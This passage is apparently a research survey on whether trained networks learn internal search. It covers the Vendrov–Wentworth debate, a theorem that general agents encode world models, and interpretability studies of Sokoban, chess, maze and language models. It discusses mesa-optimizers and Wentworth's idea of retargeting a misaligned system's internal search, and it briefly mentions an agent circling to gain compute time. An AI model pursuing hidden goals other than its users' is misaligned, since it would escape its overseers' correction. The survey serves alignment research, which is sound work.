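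Ivan Vendrov disputed this in August 2022. A short program can take an enormous amount of computation. For example, a program that sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order is short, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten different items. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer. Vendrov's example allowed 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any computation the network uses to compare options is unavailable for better heuristics. Vendrov therefore expected gradient descent to find heuristics, except in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes.

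Two days later, Wentworth's follow-up partly changed Vendrov's mind. Vendrov accepted that general ways of generating heuristics make an internal search similar to A\* much more likely, despite the computation it requires. Vendrov also accepted the argument from subgoals, but only for recurrent networks, which can run the same layers repeatedly. The popular transformer architecture couldn't do this within a single pass through its layers. If one level of search took five layers, for example, a 50-layer transformer could do at most ten levels in sequence.

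Vendrov still objected to the argument about short programs, because standard training keeps the weights small, and small weights are not the same as a short description. If most parameters were free to vary, people should be able to shrink the language model GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but Vendrov estimated that the limit was about a factor of two before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that having half the directions free would already be a lot, and had some mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions are related. They did not resolve the disagreement in that exchange.

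The fixed computation budget is a strong reason to doubt that a single pass through a network contains a long search. It doesn't rule out a short one, which could be worth the extra computation when heuristics rate a few options about equally. Interpretability researchers have since found evidence of lookahead inside trained networks. The budget argument is also weak for systems that can run the network many times before they act.

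### Millidge's predictions

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) uses a similar distinction to predict what advanced AI would look like. A *direct* optimizer searches at runtime, while an *amortized* one uses a cached policy. Millidge expected near-term general AI to combine the two but to be mostly amortized, because caching saves so much computation.

Millidge also thought that current networks would have trouble running a powerful optimizer within one forward pass (one trip of the input through the layers), because the number of steps is fixed and the network can't easily explore a branch and then backtrack. An optimizer could instead form across several passes, since a language model's earlier output becomes part of its input for the next word. Asking a model to write out its reasoning already seemed to produce basic planning.

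The prediction about several passes has held up well. Developers have since built reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. A Stanford lecture (2026) describes the change as scaling the computation used for answering as well as for training. A trained network still chooses every word, which fits a mostly amortized hybrid. Whether the written reasoning counts as search depends on what the model does with it. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge names reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers as the main algorithmic improvement of the preceding years, but stresses that it depends on good data.

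Models can do only a limited amount in a single pass, but that limit has been rising. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) measured what models can do when they aren't allowed to write out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person about three minutes. The task length at which models succeed about half the time has doubled roughly every 373 days, with an uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days. On the median trend, it would reach about 25 minutes by 2030. These results don't show that the models search internally, because better stored knowledge could also let them solve longer tasks in a single pass.

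Millidge and Vendrov both acknowledged that network designs could loosen the limit further. The 3.5-billion-parameter model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) repeats a block of its layers as many times as the user likes. It improved significantly with more repetitions, especially on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding. The repetition gives it the recurrence that Vendrov considered necessary for searching over subproblems. The extra repetitions could be carrying out an internal search or some other calculation that takes many steps.

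Millidge expected the behaviour of amortized systems to stay close to their training data and their abilities to grow fairly predictably. One criticism is that a system trained this way needn't have these safety properties if training can produce a direct optimizer inside the amortized network. Millidge discusses this possibility only in a postscript, which a commenter complained about. In reply to another comment, Millidge said there was no good model yet of the best balance between direct and amortized optimization for a fixed amount of computation. Jones had measured one such trade-off, but only in Hex, a game with a single objective and exact rules.

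### Retargeting by prompt

After OpenAI released its first reasoning models, a forum participant argued that events had undermined Shah's case. The participant said that developers were now spending large sums on what looked like inefficient search, and that users could easily change the search's goal by editing the prompt or replacing the program that judged the answers.

Shah agreed that near-future systems would be easy to retarget this way, and pointed out that prompts already retarget any chatbot. But a system can get better answers by thinking longer without having an explicit goal inside the network that researchers can find and replace. Shah seriously doubted that the first AI systems to transform society would have such a goal, and was unsure whether much later superintelligence would.

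If prompts kept working all the way up to superintelligence, Shah would conclude that alignment had turned out not to be a problem. Wentworth's proposal is meant for the case where prompts fail because the system is pursuing something other than what its users ask for. Giving a system an ordinary prompt doesn't test that case. It also can't show whether the system uses an internal search or a goal-conditioned policy, since both take the instruction as an input and can change their behaviour as soon as it changes.

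## The theorem that agents able to pursue many goals encode a world model

An agent needs some knowledge of what its actions do, whether it searches or uses a goal-conditioned policy. A theorem from Google DeepMind puts a lower limit on how much. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can query its choices can work out the transition probabilities of its environment.

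People have long disagreed about whether capable agents need a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to it directly. The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 supposedly proved that agents do need a model, but by its standard even a policy that always takes the same action could count as one.

### What counts as a general agent

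The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the state exactly, and its policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.

The simplest goals require a condition to hold now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of $n$ such sub-goals has *depth* $n$, and an agent can achieve a *composite goal* by completing any one of a set of sequences. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

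An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every composite goal $\psi$ of depth $n$ or less,

$$\Pr(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} \Pr(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

If the best possible robot would get the machine repaired or reported 80% of the time, a robot with $\delta$ = 0.25 must do so at least 60% of the time. The definition covers only performance, so it applies to any architecture and training method.

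The theorem states that for $n > 1$, the policy of such an agent determines an estimate of every transition probability. If $P$ is short for the true probability, the estimate is off by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and goals of depth 51, the largest possible error is √(0.5/50) = 0.10 for a perfect agent and √(0.5/25) = 0.14 for one with $\delta$ = 0.5. An agent with $\delta$ = 0.9 must still encode the probability to within 0.10 if it keeps to that failure rate at depth 501. For rare events, the error can be larger than the probability itself. If the true probability is 0.01, a perfect agent at depth 51 could still be off by 0.02.

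### Reading a probability from first actions

Suppose the floor of the five-by-five grid is slippery, so "right" in the centre cell works only 70% of the time. Someone who doesn't know this figure can give the agent a composite goal with two options:

- Step up first, then try "right" from the centre ten times and succeed more than $k$ times.
- Step right first, then try "right" from the centre ten times and succeed at most $k$ times.

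The agent commits itself with its first step. There is no time limit, so it can always get back to the centre for the next attempt, and its chance of success under each option depends only on the 70%:

| $k$ | More than $k$ successes | At most $k$ successes | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 15% | up |
| 6 | 65% | 35% | up |
| 7 | 38% | 62% | right |
| 8 | 15% | 85% | right |

A perfect agent switches from "up" to "right" at $k$ = 7. The recovery algorithm subtracts a half from this $k$ and divides by the number of attempts, giving an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65. With 100 attempts, the agent would switch at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695.

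An agent with $\delta$ = 0.5 can choose the less likely option if it is at least half as likely as the other. It might therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving estimates of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. A higher failure rate widens the range of possible switching points, but the agent still switches.

The algorithm uses only the agent's first action, so nobody has to watch the agent carry out these goals. Repeating the procedure for every transition recovers the whole world model. The proof also requires much less competence than the definition does. For each transition, the agent has to be good at about as many composite goals as there are attempts, a tiny fraction of all goals of that depth.

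### Goals that end after one step

A second theorem covers *myopic* agents, which only get goals they must reach with their next step. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. Moving right can be the best way to reach a neighbouring cell whether it works 20% or 90% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic policy cannot be used to bound any transition probability. They consider an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's behavior is consistent with any probability from 0 to 1. An agent needs to know the probabilities only when it has to compare sequences of several steps.

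### Testing the recovery algorithm

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each length of random walk, from 500 to 10,000 steps. They used a simpler algorithm that offers the agent a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. On the slippery grid, for example, a perfect agent prefers three successes in a row (34%) to a single failure (30%), but prefers the failure to four successes in a row (24%). The probability of success must therefore be between 0.68 and 0.72.

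The average error in the recovered probabilities was:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals hardly improved the results for the least experienced agents, presumably because those agents had learned inaccurate probabilities. Every agent failed completely at some goals of every depth. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about them, but the algorithm still worked well as long as their average failure rate was low.

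The experiment is weak evidence about how agents develop, because it didn't test whether an agent trained without a world model ends up with one. Every agent in it learned an explicit world model and planned with it. The experiment was still a fair test of whether the algorithm can recover an existing model, since the algorithm was given only the agents' choices.

### Encoding a model without searching

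The conference proceedings list the paper under an earlier title, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). "Contain", in the later title, fits the proof better than "need", since the authors point out that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

A lookup table is enough to satisfy the theorem's conditions. A designer could start with the 25 arrow tables, one for reaching each cell of the grid, and add a table that stores the first step for every goal of the ten-attempt kind. The added table would have 27,500 entries, because there are 25 × 4 × 25 = 2,500 combinations of cell, action and resulting cell, and 11 values of $k$ for each. The designer could use a world model to fill in the table, then delete the model. The agent would be perfect at these goals without predicting or comparing anything at runtime. The recovery algorithm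 would still work on it, because the entries for each transition change at the value of $k$ that reveals its probability. Goal-conditioned value functions can store the results of planning in a similar way.

The number of composite goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, according to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026). Even at depth 1, the target can be any of 2¹⁰⁰ sets of cell–action pairs on the small grid. No agent could store a separate answer for each goal, so an agent that is good at all of them has to compute its answers from something more compact. Searching with a world model would do this. A network that maps the goal directly to an action might too, if the answers share enough structure.

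The encoded model can still help with a new objective. Someone could extract the 2,500 probabilities from the table and use them to search for a route that avoids the middle column, a goal the table has no entry for. That person's program would do the search, and the agent would be no more flexible than before. Richens and colleagues hope that safety researchers could use extraction this way to check the plans of agents that understand a domain better than their supervisors do.

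The theorem applies to new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens and Everitt had earlier shown that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must learn a causal model. Adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. For example, if a state consists of two quantities that vary together, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which influences the other, but it may need to know this once somebody alters one of them.

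### Randomness and hidden states

Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below ½. The limit is there because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices reveal nothing. With $N$ attempts at the transition, the error for a random policy is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)\,L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

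For $P$ = 0.5, $\delta$ = 0.25 and 25 attempts (depth 51), this gives 0.22, compared with 0.12 for a deterministic agent. Cifuentes also proved that goals with only two options, a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough to recover the model from a deterministic agent. The error then shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than the square-root bound does.

The extended theorem also holds when the agent can't see the state, even if every state looks the same, because the proof's goals require very little skill. An agent that wanders at random will eventually pass through the centre and happen to step right as many times as necessary. Its only real decision is the first one, which requires knowing the probability. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow agents lost points, and that it does fail in some environments if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead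 of to hidden states. These caveats also weaken the original theorem as an account of real agents, whose goals rarely consist of repeating one action and counting the results.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaced the worst-case failure rate with an average over test goals, so the result can apply to agents that fail badly at a few goals. Nayebi also proved that low average regret can require memory. Suppose a robot stands at a door that leads to the kitchen in one building, while an identical door leads to the garage in another. If the robot's memory is the same in both buildings, it has to make the same bet about what lies behind the door, and it will be wrong in one of them. To keep its average regret low, it has to remember which building it entered.

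According to Nayebi, the tasks determine which knowledge an agent must have, and no theorem of this type can show that an agent must draw distinctions that no goal tests. An agent whose tasks alternate between regimes with opposite best bets must keep track of the current regime. This is a reason to expect agents with changing objectives to represent which objective applies, though they could use that representation to select a cached response.

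### Criticism of the uniform failure rate

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent meets the definition at every depth. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect deterministic agent that decides from the current state and goal alone will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can compound, so an agent that is 99% as likely as the best one to complete a sub-goal once is less than 1% as likely to complete it 500 times in a row.

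The original theorem still holds for any fixed depth. Richens and colleagues also remark that the recovered model becomes arbitrarily accurate as $n$ grows, whatever the failure rate. But Lu and colleagues' result means that an imperfect agent of this kind can't keep its failure rate constant as $n$ grows.

Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time instead. For transitions that pass their test, they guarantee a smaller error when $\delta$ is small. In their experiment, their error bound at depth 100 was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% for the original bound. The test requires a good estimate of the true probability beforehand, so it is better suited to auditing an agent in a simulator than to learning about an unfamiliar environment.

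In a maze with 625 states, agents reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both objects were at transitions that had passed, but often got stuck in loops when the objects were at transitions that had failed. A capable agent may therefore encode an accurate model of the places its goals depend on and a poor model of everywhere else.

### Agents with one fixed goal

The recovery algorithm needs answers about many goals because each answer gives only one comparison. An agent built only for the ten-attempt goal with $k$ = 5 has to encode whether the step works more than about 55% of the time, but it would behave the same way if the true rate were 60% or 95%.

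*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an ordinary fixed-reward policy reveals about the environment. An observer starts out knowing nothing about how it works and then learns which deterministic policy is optimal. For a very broad class of rewards, the observer gains exactly $n \log m$ bits, where $n$ is here the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. On the grid, that is 25 × 2 = 50 bits, or one choice among four actions per cell, which is far too little to specify 2,500 probabilities with any precision.

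An agent with a fixed goal can still have a detailed world model, and some networks trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban appear to plan although their objective never changes. But the theorem gives no reason to expect a full model in such an agent, so evidence of one has to come from examining the network itself.

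## Networks that learned to plan: Sokoban, mazes and chess

Researchers have looked for evidence of search inside several game-playing networks. In two of them, they found representations of future moves that influence the next move, although nobody programmed either network to look ahead. Whether this amounts to search depends on how the network produces those representations and whether it compares alternatives.

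### A Sokoban network that benefits from extra time

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on 900,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes each. They used model-free reinforcement learning, which gives them neither a world model nor a planning procedure. Every level had the same reward function: 10 for finishing, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for each step.

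The main network, DRC(3,3), has three layers that run three times before each move. It is also recurrent, meaning its internal state carries over from one move to the next. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a large network without recurrence.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to handle new layouts, learn from limited data and play better with more time. To test whether more time helped, they made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The agent then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network didn't improve. A plain cache lookup wouldn't benefit from the delay, but the network could have been using the time to refine a rough answer with rules of thumb. Later researchers therefore examined its activations, the numbers it computes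 as it runs.

### Reading a plan and editing it

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from a network's activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues trained probes on a network of the same design. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe used only that square's 32 activations in one layer, yet did far better than a probe given the board itself. Together, the predictions formed connected routes, including routes from boxes to targets.

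As the network ran, the routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at a time, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the routes predicted its later moves more accurately. The agent began to show this improvement at about the same point in training as it began to solve more levels when given extra time.

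A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. *Searching for Search*, an essay on how to look for internal search, gives the example of a probe for king safety in a chess network. The probe might instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which is correlated with king safety. Researchers therefore edit the activations and check whether behaviour changes as expected.

Suppose a square has activations (1, 2), and the probe's weights are (0.5, 1) for "right" and (2, 0) for "up". The scores are 2.5 and 2, so the probe predicts "right". Adding the weights for "up" changes the activations to (3, 2) and the scores to 3.5 and 6. If the network uses this information, the box should now go up.

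Bush and colleagues tried such edits on 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and on 200 more with a short and a long route for a box. They edited the short route's squares towards "never" and the start of the long route towards the desired direction. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route:

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
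| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These were simple, handmade levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used hard levels from a standard collection. The researchers' probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the network's plan changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked without an obvious deadlock. Edits to the agent's own route worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the more generous count. When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

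The same study found that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Its plans were worse than usual when it began to circle and improved faster while it circled. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the early circles. Training apparently favoured circling because it gave the network more time to compute before an irreversible push.

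### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that they could read the plan without a probe. The network's state consists of 96 channels, each with one number per square. In 59 of them, the numbers represent routes. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right.

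Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%. Edits to the box channels produced a different intended move in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the earlier probe's best-case figure. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes had also given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

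In simplified form, the network builds a route as follows:

1. It activates short pieces of route next to the boxes and targets.
2. Connections between channels extend each piece by a square or so at a time, either straight ahead or around a turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where two routes would send a box in different directions, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker one.

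The connections in step 2 form part of a world model because they encode which square a push leads to. They also work on levels larger than the 10 × 10 ones used in training. The researchers got the network to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying these connections by 1.4.

It is less clear whether this is search. The 2024 paper defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted results and selecting the one with the highest value. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't do this. It found no stored value for each plan, and the thinking time a level required didn't correlate with the number of positions A\* had to expand. The 2025 paper describes two equally good routes that are active together until one suppresses the other, and presents the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer.

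That claim is only partly convincing. The network does generate and compare routes, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. The reward function penalises every step, yet the activations for a route don't record its length. The network tends to choose short routes because all routes grow at a similar speed and a short one connects to the target sooner. Sobal and colleagues could reverse their planner's preference by changing the sign of a cost function, but that isn't possible here because the preference for short routes is built into the process.

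The network's recurrence also partly addresses Vendrov's objection that a fixed amount of computation leaves little room for search, because the network can continue computing a plan after making its next move. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that recurrent Sokoban agents did best with two to four layers, while non-recurrent agents with a large computing budget were still improving at 16 layers.

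### Look-ahead in a single pass

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of the chess program Leela without the program's tree search. The network has no recurrence and runs its 15 layers only once for each position.

In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to the square g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4, the third move counting both players'. If the network looks ahead, its preference for the knight move should depend on information about the rook move.

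To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected a weaker network's. They ran Leela on both versions, then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. This technique is called *activation patching*. If the output changed a lot, that square held information the network needed.

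Patching the third move's destination in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the first move's destination or the altered square also had a large effect, as expected. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Leela is a transformer, so it has components called attention heads that pass information between squares. One head often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Blocking this single connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe also identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

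This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. But Jenner and colleagues kept only the roughly 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't, so the results are only weak evidence about ordinary positions. They also followed only the best line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares it with others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varied greatly between positions.

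Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move the network would play at each layer if the later layers contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer produced the right move but the final output was wrong. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

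The later layers tend to favour safe moves, a sensible preference in most games. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened that preference by editing the activations, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. A heuristic had overridden the result of looking ahead. The objective wasn't at fault, because Leela's training method would have assigned 93.1% of the probability to the right move on average. Later heuristics could also override a search with a new goal, which is a problem for Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search.

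### Steering a mouse through a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to redirect a trained network that controls a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

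About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The researchers could also steer the mouse by setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value, which often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured how well this worked by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct path to a chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 over all squares when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

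These figures are averages per step, not success rates for whole paths. With a mean of 0.647, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a detour only about 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰), and with 0.695, about 2.6% of the time. The averages combine easy and hard target squares. Steering worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the path to the top right corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the researchers had probably not found every part of the network that tracks the cheese.

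A forum post about the project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes the edit as "locally retargeting the search", but the experiments don't show that the network searches. A goal-conditioned policy that takes the cheese's position as an input would respond in much the same way. The edit makes the network act as if the cheese were somewhere else, but it doesn't give the network a new kind of goal, such as staying away from the cheese or visiting two squares in order.

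*Searching for Goals* tests Wentworth's proposal more directly, on a small agent in a toy open-ended environment. The author looked for information about the agent's goals and tried to make the agent pursue other goals by editing its activations. The agent appeared to have at least partly retargetable "goal-conditioned reflexes", but no long-term reasoning that could be redirected to a new goal. A more capable agent might be different.

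### Heuristics that add up to search

A sceptic can describe all these networks as collections of heuristics. The Sokoban network extends a route, erases it if it hits a wall, and keeps the strongest activation. Leela has attention heads that follow the moves of particular pieces, and a general preference for safety. *Searching for Search* suggests that transformers may use only "a giant bag of heuristics". Sandmann and colleagues cite research in which networks did arithmetic this way, even though arithmetic seems suited to a general algorithm.

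Simple local rules can make up a search if together they generate options, predict their results and choose between them. Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, repeatedly picks the nearest unfinished place and updates the distances to its neighbours. The Sokoban network searches to a limited extent, with a fixed standard for choosing. Leela's network clearly represents future moves, and there is some evidence that it considers alternatives. The maze experiments don't establish either.

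Researchers can also miss a network's search by looking for the wrong thing. For example, a chess network might search over threats it has to answer instead of sequences of moves, and a probe trained to find future moves could overlook that search.

The reward function stayed the same while all three networks trained, but the positions of the targets and the cheese varied. Moving the mark on the five-by-five grid counted as a new objective, and by that standard the Sokoban network had to handle many objectives, all of one kind and all visible in its input. Leela's objective never varied, yet its network learned to look ahead. Varied positions can therefore be enough for a network to learn this kind of planning, even if its objective never changes, as the bit-budget model of Hubinger and colleagues would predict.

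Changing objectives might still make planning more likely or easier to redirect. The maze network was one of 15, each trained with the cheese placed within a region of a different size, from one square to 15 × 15. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the internals of one network, but comparing all 15 could show whether a goal that moves more produces a different mechanism. A stronger test would train two groups of Sokoban networks on the same levels, one always rewarded for putting boxes on targets and the other sometimes instructed to keep them off. If changing objectives favour search that can be redirected, the second group should be more likely to develop a planning process that also works for a third instruction.

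## Language models retargeted by instructions

A language model gets a new objective whenever a user types a new request. The same weights can translate a letter in one message and look for a bug in a program in the next, with no training in between. Language models have to accept a wider range of objectives than route planners or simulated robots do, so if frequent changes favour search, the effect should be easy to see in language models.

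### From predicting text to following instructions

Developers first train a network to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The text includes translations, worked exercises and answered questions, so to predict it well, the network has to become fairly good at translating, solving exercises and answering questions. But when given a question, it might write four more instead of answering, because many exams are lists of questions.

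*Instruction tuning* fixes this with further training on instructions paired with good responses. Google's FLAN (2021) was an early example. Its developers rewrote dozens of existing datasets as instructions, and the tuned model improved even on types of task left out of the tuning. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) added human feedback. People ranked several answers to the same prompt, a second network learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning pushed the model towards answers that the second network scored highly. More recently, developers have also used short programs to compute the reward, such as one that checks whether a keyword appears three times (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, *LIFT*, 2026).

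### The objective as part of the input

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, define the task formally for a set of 2,716 test conversations. A conversation $x$ contains the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and sometimes a *system prompt*, a block of standing instructions that usually comes from the company running the service. It also contains $k$ constraints, each of which stays in force once somebody has stated it. The model's final response $r$ passes if

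$$\text{pass}(x, r) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} v_j(x, r)$$

equals 1, where $v_j$ is 1 if the response meets constraint $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a user asks for a packing list, then limits it to 50 words, then asks for it in French. A 40-word list in English scores 1 × 0 = 0.

The model is a policy $\pi(r \mid x)$, and it is goal-conditioned by definition because $x$ contains both the situation and the objective. The model has access to sentences that describe the functions $v_j$, but not to the functions themselves, and its design doesn't require it to score a response before producing it.

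Text can specify far more objectives than a table could hold. Xu and colleagues use 54 types of format constraint, which allow up to 24,804 combinations of three, not counting different keywords and numbers. A model that handles many of these combinations must build its responses from reusable parts, whether or not it searches.

In another sense, the objective never changes, because human feedback trains the model on one fixed standard, roughly "give the response that people would prefer after this conversation". The instruction is part of the situation, like the positions of the targets in Sokoban. The standard also covers qualities the user didn't mention, such as politeness, which a new instruction doesn't necessarily remove.

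### Task vectors

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs "hot → cold" and "big → small" and ends with "fast →". A language model will probably continue with "slow", even though nobody has told it to find opposites. This ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning. In simple cases, researchers have found a compact representation of the task inside the model.

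Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, showed that the result often has a simple form:

$$y = T(x;\, \theta(S))$$

Here $S$ is the set of examples, $x$ is the new word, $T$ is the network and $\theta(S)$ is a single *task vector* computed from the examples. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes how researchers usually extract and test one:

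1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate the same task.
2. Average its activations at the arrows, in one particular layer.
3. Give the model a new word with no examples, and add the average to its activations.

If the vector encodes the task, the model now produces the opposite of the new word. The task vector plays much the same role as the vector $z_r$ that retargets a forward-backward robot.

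Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, independently found similar vectors and traced them to a small number of attention heads. The vectors also worked in ordinary text unlike the original lists. Adding two of them made the model perform a new, combined task to some extent.

Later work has found limits to task vectors. Injecting one only partly restores the behaviour that the examples produce, according to a summary in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026). *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective vectors tend to appear only at key points, such as the colon just before an answer, and describes failed attempts to get function vectors to work on Gemma 3 models. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector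 is a weighted sum of the examples, but says that how these vectors form and encode tasks is poorly understood.

Adding a task vector retargets a network from the inside, which is what Wentworth hoped to do with a network's search. But the tasks are small, and the vector selects a transformation the model can already perform. The experiments don't show that the model searches, or that it also compresses a page of detailed instructions into a single vector.

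### Several constraints at once

Frontier models score close to 100% on IFEval, an older test with 25 types of format constraint. Xu and colleagues used newer types, with up to three per conversation. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Every task was possible, since the researchers kept only those that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in at least one of eight attempts. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since the study.

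With three constraints, most models' pass rates were about a third of their single-constraint rates. For a model that met one constraint 41% of the time, a third is about 14%. If success on each constraint were independent, that model would meet all three 0.41³ = 7% of the time. Combining constraints therefore lowered pass rates less than it would have under independence, perhaps partly because the filter removed the most difficult combinations.

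Goldstein and colleagues gave models longer jobs. In most of their tasks, a model had to write a document in which each constraint applied to one section, for example that the section on history should be in German. In the rest, every constraint applied to the whole document. The score is a weighted share of the constraints met, so it is more lenient than Xu and colleagues' pass rate:

| Model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole document |
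|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

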